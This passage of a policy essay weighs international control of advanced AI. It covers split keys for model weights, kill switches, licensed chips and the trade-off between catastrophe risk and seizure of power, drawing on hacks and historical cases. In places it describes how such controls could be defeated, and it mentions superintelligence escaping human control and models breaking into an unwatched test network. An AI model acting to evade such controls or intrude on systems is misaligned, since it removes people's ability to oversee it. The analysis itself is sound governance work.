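If there is also a 2 per cent chance that a single cause, such as a flaw in shared software, corrupts all nine holders at once, the chance of abuse with six holders needed rises from 0.006 per cent to about 2 per cent, roughly 300 times higher. With fifteen holders and ten needed, the chance of abuse through independent corruption would be less than one in five million, but the shared cause would keep the total at about 2 per cent. Halving the shared risk would therefore reduce the chance of abuse more than adding any number of holders.

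Ronin, a network that moved cryptocurrency for an online game, had nine key holders and required five signatures. In March 2022, hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea stole about $620 million from it. One company, Sky Mavis, controlled four of the nine keys. A fifth holder had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf the previous year, and nobody had cancelled the permission. The hackers could therefore get all five signatures by breaking into one company, and the theft went unnoticed for six days.

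Careful vetting does not guarantee independence either. In January 2014 the US Air Force suspended 92 of roughly 190 missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, who had cheated on proficiency tests or known of the cheating. All had passed individual screening, but they shared a workplace, commanders and pressure to get perfect scores.

The holders in an AI scheme should therefore have different employers, courts, security services and equipment suppliers. If the United States insisted on several key shares to match its vote in Forethought's project, the project would have fewer independent holders than one would expect from its list of members.

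The root key needs only three of seven officers. At the same 10 per cent odds, three or more would be corrupt about 2.6 per cent of the time, but five or more would be missing or unwilling only 0.02 per cent of the time. This balance suits a system that must never stop working. Corrupt officers would also need help from the operator's staff and would have to act in front of cameras.

### Splitting an AI model

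Forethought suggests Shamir's method as one way to divide the encrypted model weights among the project's nine founders. The project could encrypt the weights with one short key and split only the key. The key would need to be recoverable from fewer than nine shares. Otherwise, any founder could block access to the model by withholding its share, and losing a single share would make the weights unrecoverable.

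Shared keys would protect the stored weights well, even from a host government that seized the disks. The protection ends when the model runs, because the chips can only compute with weights that are whole and readable. Forethought's plan would put half of the computing power in the United States, so American engineers would work beside running copies of the model, however well the stored copies were protected.

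Some processors keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, a design meant to protect the data even from the machine's owner. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors of this kind, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They also showed that the attack could undermine similar protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a host government would have.

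Computers can in principle run a model on shares of the weights without combining them, much as in threshold signing. But a large model needs billions of calculations for every word, while a signature needs only a handful. In 2023, researchers running a small language model this way took about five minutes to produce one token (roughly a word). A model of that size can normally produce about 30 tokens a second, so this was around 9,000 times slower.

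Joint control therefore works best for rare, deliberate acts, such as copying the weights to a new site, handing them to a company or publishing them. It can't ensure that the people who run the model every day use it only as the partners agreed.

### One country to stop, several to start

Major decisions in Forethought's plan would need broad agreement, but the leaders of any one founding country could use a kill switch to stop the work. This fits the main fear behind the project, because starting something dangerous may be irreversible, while a mistaken stop usually wastes only time and money.

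As the table above shows, if any one of nine founders can use the switch alone and each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one could misuse it. Requiring three founders to act together would cut that to about 5 per cent. The chance of having too few honest founders to stop a dangerous model would still be only three in a million, though honest founders may be slow to see the danger or afraid to annoy Washington. A better rule might let any founder pause the work for three days and require two more to extend the pause. Hospitals and banks that used the models would need a way to keep running during a pause.

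A switch also has to work when the host doesn't want it to, but engineers in the host country could disconnect it or feed it false signals that everything had stopped. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches anyway, and mentions a milder version suggested by Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's chips and could destroy its share at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement.

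A founder that kept its chips on its own soil could carry out this threat without anyone's help, but doing so would slow a captor down without stopping it. If the United States captured the authority while owning half of the chips, and the other founders destroyed all of theirs, a three-month training run would take the Americans six months. Destroying the chips would also be expensive, which would make a false alarm more harmful and a bluff more likely to fail. Designers could lower the cost by copying the milder devices in the nuclear handbook, which let people disable some weapons without blowing them up. A chip that needed repair at the factory would be out of action for months, but its owner would not have to buy a new one.

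### Chips that need a licence

Researchers have also proposed building controls on use into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, described a small extra processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that would check how an AI chip was being used. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposed putting thousands of separate security blocks on each chip, so that a thief would have to defeat many of them to use the chip without permission.

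Such a chip would generate a random number and send it to the licensing authority, which would sign a licence containing that number and an allowance, such as a set number of calculations. The chip would check the signature and run until it had used up the allowance. An old licence would not work again because the chip would have generated a new random number.

With threshold signing, several governments could issue these licences jointly. The chip would need to store only one public key for checking signatures, and the governments could give new holders new shares of the signing key without changing the chips. They would have to trust the old holders to delete their shares, though, because enough old shares could still be combined to make a valid signature.

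The allowances would have to be small. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would need less than two days to pass the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, and a month's licence would let it continue for four more weeks. Daily licences would keep the cluster under control, but officials in nine countries would then have to approve thousands of routine requests a day, and would almost certainly let software approve most of them. Counting a chip's calculations also doesn't reveal what they are for, so the same allowance could serve a hospital or a weapons programme.

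Countries have reason to distrust a chip lock that somebody else controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have them. Beijing might more readily accept a licence that needed Chinese as well as American consent. But each government could then stop the other's chips by withholding its signature, unless the treaty let other members outvote it.

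### Approving without looking

Joint approval fails if the approvers don't examine what they approve. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles carrying nuclear warheads onto a bomber by mistake, and a crew flew them to Louisiana. Several teams should have checked the missiles, but they skipped the checks or did them badly, and nobody noticed the error for about 36 hours. The people involved had done similar work many times without finding a misplaced live warhead.

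Diligent approvers can also be deceived about what they are signing. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that required several people, each with a separate key, to approve large transfers. The hackers, whom the FBI identified as North Korean, had altered the website that all the approvers used to view and sign transactions. It displayed a routine transfer between Bybit's own accounts, but the approvers were actually signing a change that gave the hackers control.

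An AI authority could reduce this risk by having each government build its own software to read requests, and by sending occasional false requests to see whether anyone rejects them. It could also limit joint approval to a few important decisions, so that officials have time to think about each one.

Pressure on keyholders is harder to deal with. A government can order its representative to sign, threaten the person's family or replace anyone who refuses, and a coerced signature works as well as a willing one. A key share held abroad is safer from a domestic faction than one held by a civil servant in the capital. But Stone's account of the IMF suggests that a powerful partner can often get what it wants with a phone call.

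### Keys under doormats

*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by fifteen prominent computer scientists and security experts including Bellovin, examined calls by American and British leaders for technology companies to guarantee police access to encrypted messages. The paper argued that such access would make systems more complex and so more likely to have flaws, and that anyone who stole the access keys could read everything the police could. It also argued that splitting the keys would not solve the problem, because police wanted access quickly, which would make it impractical to keep the keys offline or divide them among several holders.

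The US government had already tried split keys in 1993, when it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while two federal agencies each held half of the key needed to listen in. The next year the computer scientist Matt Blaze found that users could defeat the system without obtaining either half of the key. The chip checked the data that identified its key with a code only 16 bits long, so a user could try random values until the chip accepted a false one. That took 65,536 attempts on average, which a computer could make in less than an hour. While this flaw let users evade surveillance, the intruders who used the police functions in Greek telephone exchanges and the Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon later exploited built-in access to spy on others.

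The argument is stronger for some AI locks than for others. A thief who took over a monitoring device could see whatever inspectors can see inside a data centre, and one who took over a remote kill command could shut down hospitals and banks. Expiring licences give a thief less power, because a stolen signing key would allow the thief to run unlicensed chips but not to read anyone's data or stop anyone else's machines. The danger with licences is that an attacker could disable the licensing system until existing licences expired, which would stop every chip that depended on it.

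*Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 paper on government access to encrypted data, identified a problem that also applies to emergency powers over AI. The faster an authority must be able to stop a dangerous model, the fewer people it can consult and the more likely it is to keep the keys online. Decisions to release weights could go through a slow, offline approval process, but an emergency stop would need keys that officials can reach at any hour, and these would be easier to steal.

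### When the mathematics fails

Shamir's splitting method can't be broken by calculation, but the encryption and signatures used with it can be. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme proposed as an American standard and designed to resist quantum computers. The Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a way to effectively halve the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

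If a forger would have needed 2^128 steps (about 3 × 10^38), halving the key's strength cuts that to 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19). No computer could complete 2^128 steps, but a well-funded state could probably complete 2^64. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so its failure harmed no one. A similar flaw in the signatures on licensed chips would let smugglers run them without permission, and the authority might not find out for months.

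The people who run the root key plan for replacing it. Its current type, 2,048-bit RSA, has an expected life of five years under the IANA policy. At the November 2026 ceremony they prepared separate sets of signatures for going ahead with a change of key, extending the current stage and backing out. Replacing a key is harder on chips, which may be in thousands of buildings under unfriendly governments and run for years. Designers could make each chip check two signatures based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. They would also need a way to update the chips if one method failed, but anyone able to send a false update could remove the lock. The update key would therefore need at least as many independent holders as the key that signs licences.

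## Is a central authority more dangerous than having none?

A sole sanctioned developer may well be more dangerous than having no central authority. A regulator that oversees several competing developers is much easier to defend. Decentralists think concentrating control of AI is more dangerous than spreading it, and centralists think the opposite. Most people on each side accept that both dangers are real. They disagree mainly about whether ordinary defences could protect the world from many small groups with powerful AI, whether a few people would end up in control anyway, and whether anyone could undo a capture.

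### The case for spreading control

In Forethought's comparison of one Western AGI project with several, Hadshar and Davidson concluded that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they were very unsure. A merged project would have more resources than any single company, and no Western competitors with the skill and motive to expose its abuses. It would also have less reason to share its best models. Competing companies have to sell good services quickly and cheaply, so outsiders get AI nearly as capable as the developers' own. Hadshar and Davidson also expected a single project to become entangled with the US government, partly because a president with limited time could watch one project much more closely than five.

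A law could require the project to sell access and accept outside checks. Hadshar and Davidson replied that such rules would depend on policy, which is easier to reverse than competition. A company that stops selling good products loses customers, but a monopoly that breaks a rule faces consequences only if someone can still enforce it. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no design that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

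Some decentralists compare a central AI authority to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even people who want to use it for good. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can refuse to help them, and someone powerful enough to ignore everybody else would lose that restraint. The authority would also attract people who want power. Even a kind ruler would leave everyone else at the ruler's mercy, which the philosopher Philip Pettit calls domination. A coalition of governments would reduce these dangers because its members would still depend on one another, but people outside the coalition would still be largely at its mercy.

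Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks a central authority can cause the disasters it is meant to prevent. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) gives examples from the COVID-19 pandemic. Research funded by several governments may have started it, the WHO took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory measures caused a political backlash. The first example is unproven, since the WHO's experts could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory leak. Buterin also thinks militaries are the most likely to create a disastrous superintelligence, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

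His alternative is to speed up the development of technologies that help people defend themselves without relying on a central power. In his example, a city stops a new virus with air filters, cheap home tests and vaccine recipes that any modern hospital can follow. For AI, he would make people pay for the harm they cause or allow. If an AI hacked a computer and used it in a catastrophe, the computer's owner could be liable, which would give millions of owners a reason to secure their machines.

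Buterin would still accept one central power if liability proved too weak. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military, all signed an approval each week. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. One approval would cover every chip, so nobody could exempt an ally or punish a single company. But any one of the three bodies could stop every chip by refusing to sign. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, there would be a 27 per cent chance that at least one was. But a corrupt signatory would have less to gain than an official with a selective kill switch, because its allies' chips would stop too.

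In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", also object to licensing, arguing that controlling access to dangerous AI relies on a single barrier. One discovery that made training much cheaper could break it and leave an unprepared society exposed. To maintain it, governments would have to restrict models that anyone can download, then ordinary paid access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Similar demands would follow with the next powerful technology, so an emergency measure could become a permanent power over what people may build and publish.

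Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. They would invest in it and make it central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. If so, an authority that only limited access would be restricting models that most attackers already had.

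### The case for central control

Supporters of a central authority start from the possibility that some technologies are too dangerous for a divided world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball would destroy the civilisation that drew it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't undo an invention.

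In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would eventually fail, because students everywhere could rediscover the method. Governments might try to confiscate glass and search homes, but a few people would still want to destroy cities. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom thinks humanity has survived so far more through luck than through care.

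His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
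- People and governments have very varied motives, and a few would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Bostrom argues that if the alternative were that bad, even people who distrust surveillance would reasonably accept much more of it.

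A general defence against what Bostrom calls black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them, would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. No currently proposed AI authority would have anything like that power. The proposals are closer to what he calls partial protection, such as making a few closely monitored companies the only source of manufactured DNA. Bostrom considers it an open question whether any black balls exist, and says his paper alone can't settle whether more surveillance would be desirable. Scientists can also often see a danger coming and choose another line of research, which would restrict freedom far less than policing everybody afterwards.

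MIRI's researchers answer the charge that their treaty would enable authoritarian rule by pointing to the danger of superintelligence itself. Scher and colleagues expect a private company to build it, perhaps in partnership with government agencies. If it obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, and nobody else could remove them. The treaty would prevent anyone from having that power. The officials who ran the treaty could misuse chip tracking or the monitoring of researchers, but Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts some nuclear research. They would limit the added risk with narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries.

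This reply is more convincing to readers who are more optimistic than MIRI. The handful of people would rule only if their superintelligence did what they wanted, and Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will learn how to ensure this in time. On their view, the race is more likely to end with humans losing control than with a few people gaining it. Their case for the treaty therefore depends mostly on the danger of extinction. Someone who thinks that danger is small would accept that the treaty reduces concentration of power only if they also believed that one company would pull far ahead.

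In Forethought's note on an international project, MacAskill argues for a monopoly. He tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies to a purely American government project, regulated private companies, or a project run by the United Nations. He argues that a monopoly could slow down for a few months at the most dangerous stage without losing its lead. Each member of the coalition would fear being disempowered by the others and would demand checks. Few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so a group of them is much less likely than any single leader to support a seizure of power.

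The checks in MacAskill's plan are weaker than this argument suggests, because the United States could make ordinary decisions alone and might control the major ones too. He has since come to think that AI may speed up its own development only modestly. That would weaken the case for a monopoly and make it less likely that a single company could dominate the world if governments did nothing.

### Regulators and monopolies

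Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation, by which they mean having only one developer, is probably harmful. One of their examples of a well-governed alternative has several projects, each of which needs a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI. Their conclusion therefore doesn't count against every kind of central authority.

The decentralists' arguments apply to the two arrangements in different degrees.

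| Argument | Sole developer | Regulator over several developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside has the skill to expose abuses | Applies strongly | Mostly doesn't apply, because competitors remain |
| Insiders can use the strongest AI before others can defend themselves | Applies strongly | Applies if the regulator secretly favours one developer |
| The public gets much weaker AI than the people in charge | Applies strongly | Applies if the regulator delays releases for long |
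| One technical advance could get round the controls | Applies | Applies |
| Emergency powers could grow and become permanent | Applies | Applies strongly |

The American government's actions against Anthropic in 2026 show what officials can do even when no developer has a monopoly. They cost the company a lot of money and took two models offline, but customers could turn to OpenAI or Google, and outsiders could compare Anthropic's model with a competitor's. If Anthropic had been the only legal developer, the same pressure could have determined what the country's only advanced AI would do.

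A regulator could also create a monopoly by approving only one applicant, or by setting rules that only one company can meet. Tracking how many developers are approved each year would give useful early warning. MIRI's technical body would ban everyone from training frontier models, so whoever captured it could create a monopoly by exempting a single laboratory.

Bostrom's argument supports a regulator more than a monopoly. If the danger is that thousands of people could misuse a technology, the remedy is to monitor access to it, and several licensed suppliers can do that. The best argument for a single developer is that it could slow down without a competitor overtaking it. A regulator could achieve much of the same effect at home by limiting all developers equally, but neither arrangement would bind China without its agreement.

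### Comparing the two risks

An authority is worth having if the reduction in catastrophe, weighted by how bad a catastrophe would be, exceeds the increase in seizures of power, weighted by how bad a seizure would be. Let C₀ and C₁ be the chance of an AI catastrophe without and with the authority. Let S₀ and S₁ be the chance that a small group seizes lasting control without and with it. If L_C and L_S are the losses from each, the authority is worth having when

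(C₀ − C₁) × L_C > (S₁ − S₀) × L_S

Suppose, for illustration, that the authority would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 4 per cent and raise the risk of seizure from 3 to 8 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the authority is worth having, because it lowers one risk by 6 percentage points and raises the other by 5. If it raised the risk of seizure to 10 per cent instead, an increase of 7 points, it would not be worth having. Nobody can estimate these risks to within two percentage points, so a confident answer either way would require a much larger difference between the two changes.

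The comparison also has to allow for capture that makes the authority fail at safety. A company that captured its regulator might want only an easy test and have no interest in ruling anyone. Suppose the authority has a one in five chance of being captured in this way, and then gives no protection. The average risk of catastrophe with the authority is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 per cent. The authority then reduces that risk by only 4.8 points, which is less than the 5-point rise in seizure risk. With these figures, the authority stops being worthwhile once the chance of such a capture exceeds one in six.

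| Illustrative assumption, with equal losses | Catastrophe risk | Seizure risk | Net benefit in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% → 4% | 3% → 8% | +1 |
| Authority is easier to seize | 10% → 4% | 3% → 10% | −1 |
| One in five chance of capture that removes all protection | 10% → 5.2% | 3% → 8% | −0.2 |
| Good defences would exist anyway | 6% → 3% | 3% → 8% | −2 |
| Power would concentrate anyway | 10% → 4% | 12% → 8% | +10 |

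In the last row the authority reduces both risks, which is what Scher and colleagues claim for their treaty.

Extinction and dictatorship may not be equally bad. Someone who thinks extinction is twice as bad would count the 6-point gain as 12, which would justify the authority even if seizure risk rose to 10 per cent. Someone who thinks a permanent world dictatorship would be worse than a catastrophe that people survived would give more weight to the risk of seizure. The size of the starting risk matters at least as much. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, acknowledged that many people put it higher, and had not modelled how to weigh it against the risk of seized power. If an authority could cut a 50 per cent risk to 30 per cent, and the two outcomes were equally bad, seizure would have to become more than 20 points more likely to outweigh the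 benefit.

A regulator might reduce the risk of catastrophe less than a sole developer would, say from 10 per cent to 6 per cent. But if it raised the risk of seizure only from 3 per cent to 5 per cent, it would still be better than the starting case in the table. This result depends on the assumed numbers, but there is fairly good reason to expect that a regulator would be harder to use to seize power, since it would not control the strongest AI itself. The formula leaves out the benefits of AI that either kind of authority would delay, such as new medicines. MIRI's ban would probably lose the most of these benefits.

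### Can defenders cope with many small attackers?

Cybersecurity provides the decentralists' best evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage and that teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies responded by improving their software, paying people who reported flaws, and adopting automated tools that find flaws far faster than a person can. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. The tools were freely available to attackers too, but defenders often gained more because they had fuller access to their own systems.

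Defenders in this history were losing for a while, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to powerful AI to be smooth either. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices are poorly defended. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than people can guard against the risks. OpenAI's models also easily broke into the UK AI Security Institute's unwatched test network, which suggests that leaving a system unattended has become much more dangerous.

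Scher and colleagues think this kind of delay could be fatal. Even if defenders eventually gain the advantage, there will probably be a period in which AI can attack systems that nobody has yet strengthened. They also expect at least one new technology to be too hard to defend against, and name biological weapons as a possible example.

Defence against biological weapons is harder to judge because there have been few attacks to learn from. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments could therefore screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps, whether or not a model had helped the attacker. These are good measures, but several are central controls over a narrow supply, much like Bostrom's monitored DNA companies, so even a critic of licensing AI may need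 to license something else.

Both sides have a point, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that a million people could launch a devastating attack, and that each has a one in a million chance of trying in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt each year is then 63 per cent. If defences stop 99 per cent of attempts, the chance that one succeeds over ten years is about 10 per cent. If a licensing system instead limited the ability to a thousand people, the chance would be about 1 per cent without any defences. Using both would reduce it to about 0.01 per cent. Strong defences may therefore be insufficient when very many people can attack, and access limits may be insufficient if they leak.

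Limits on access to the best AI models will probably not hold for long. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, while Buterin guesses that a laptop can do whatever a supercomputer could do about five years earlier. An authority could slow this by restricting research as well, as MIRI proposes, but that would limit freedom more. Any delay would still be valuable if defenders used it, but officials who have a licensing system may feel less need to pay for protecting hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience is politically harder because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company.

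The evidence therefore favours resilience against ordinary cyberattacks, and some central control over any technology that could kill millions in a single successful attack. An authority limited to that purpose would have fewer excuses to interfere with everything else.

### Would a few people gain control anyway?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government. The project would decide whose instructions its systems follow. If AI then improved very quickly, the project could automate most of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. Others would then have power only if the project chose to share it. The note doesn't claim that this is certain, and the scenario depends on progress being very fast, long-lasting and possible without much outside help.

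The same note gives a reason to doubt MIRI's picture of a few executives in charge. A private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its own government has far more force and can monitor it or take it over. The letter that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 supports this. But government intervention shifts the danger to the government rather than removing it. Forethought expects a government would probably take over a successful private project hastily and without involving other countries, which is close to the worst way to create a central authority.

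A country without an AI regulator still has a president, spy agencies, export controls and contracts to award, so "no authority" is a misleading description of the alternative. An informal system can be easier to capture than a formal one, because nobody has written down who decides or how to appeal. People who want to spread power therefore have to restrain the existing government as well as refuse to create a new agency.

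Hadshar and Davidson don't think a single AGI project is inevitable. Rising costs reduce the number of developers, but a market can support two if its revenue is more than double the cost of building AGI, and competition laws discourage monopolies. A leading developer might still gain a decisive advantage by automating its own research. To prevent that, governments could require it to accept outside oversight, offer cheap access to models close to the best, and sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of its effective computing power. One of the best decentralist plans therefore needs a regulator to enforce its rules.

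The evidence in late 2026 is mixed. Several companies are still competing at the frontier, and models that anyone can download are only months behind, so no developer has pulled far ahead. Kapoor and colleagues think that how quickly people and institutions adapt will limit AI's effects on society more than the models' abilities will. If so, even a project with the best AI would need time to turn it into control over armies and economies. But AI research is becoming more automated, and if AI began to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does now.

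The danger of either option depends on how fast AI advances, which is uncertain. Slow progress would give defenders and competitors time to adapt, so having no authority would be less dangerous. Rapid progress would make having no authority more dangerous, but would also give whoever captured one much more power. People sometimes make their preferred option look better than it is by assuming rapid progress when they describe one option and slow progress when they describe the other.

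### Could anyone undo a capture?

Kapoor and Narayanan point to one case in which Americans got a power back from their government. In the 1990s, US officials restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer under an arms-export law for releasing some. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. They cite the growth of the FBI's surveillance after a wave of dynamite terrorism as an opposite case. J. Edgar Hoover's career shows that one person can hold such a power for decades.

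The encryption controls hurt companies and programmers who knew about them and could sue, while many of the FBI's targets did not know what it was doing. Openly refusing a company a licence resembles the encryption controls. Secretly monitoring researchers, or passing laboratories' secrets to a friendly firm, resembles the FBI's conduct and would probably last longer. Two examples can't establish how often reversal succeeds, however.

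MIRI presents the authority it proposes as temporary. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares it to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Soviet Union and the Western powers against Germany, and argues that coalitions last only as long as the threat. Chinese Nationalists and Communists, for example, suspended their civil war to fight Japan and resumed it afterwards. But a war usually has a visible end. Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions only after researchers had a record of solving the relevant safety problems for years and agreed that their methods worked, among other possible conditions. Whoever captured the authority could keep the restrictions in place by finding an expert who wanted more time. Coalitions also do not always disband promptly. MIRI lists the campaign against Islamic State as running from 2014 to 2019, but American troops stayed in Syria and Iraq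 for years after the group had lost its last territory.

A fixed end date makes it harder to quietly extend an interim authority. Forethought's draft treaty for an international project is interim, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, since the United States accepted the loss of its majority when the permanent agreement replaced the interim one. But it gave up control only of a satellite network, and kept its armed forces and its ability to launch satellites. A country that controlled AGI for five years might have far more to lose by sharing it. The draft also doesn't specify who would be in charge if the members failed to agree on new terms.

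Removing a captor from a regulator would be difficult, but the methods are familiar. Legislators could change the law, companies could sue, and competing developers would still have their models and staff. Someone who captured a sole developer could use the developer's AI to replace people who might refuse orders, and no other company would be ready to take over. Capture of Buterin's chip approvals would be easier to end than either, provided the members had agreed in advance how to replace a body that refused to sign.

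Centralists can reply that human extinction is irreversible, while even long dictatorships have fallen. This is a good reason to give extinction more weight, but it is less persuasive when a dictatorship controls superhuman AI, because past dictators aged, quarrelled with their generals and depended on soldiers who could desert. If people could end half of the seizures of power quickly and with little harm, the 7-point rise in the second row of the table would count as only 3.5 points, and the authority would be worth having after all.

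A monopoly could be designed to make recovery from capture more likely. Hadshar and Davidson's rule about selling older weights would keep other companies within reach of the leader. A tenfold gap in effective computing power equals about two years of algorithmic progress at the rate MIRI cites, and less calendar time if training runs are also growing. Companies that far behind could probably take over from a captured project, but only if they had the chips, and whoever captured a sole developer would have a strong reason to keep chips from them.
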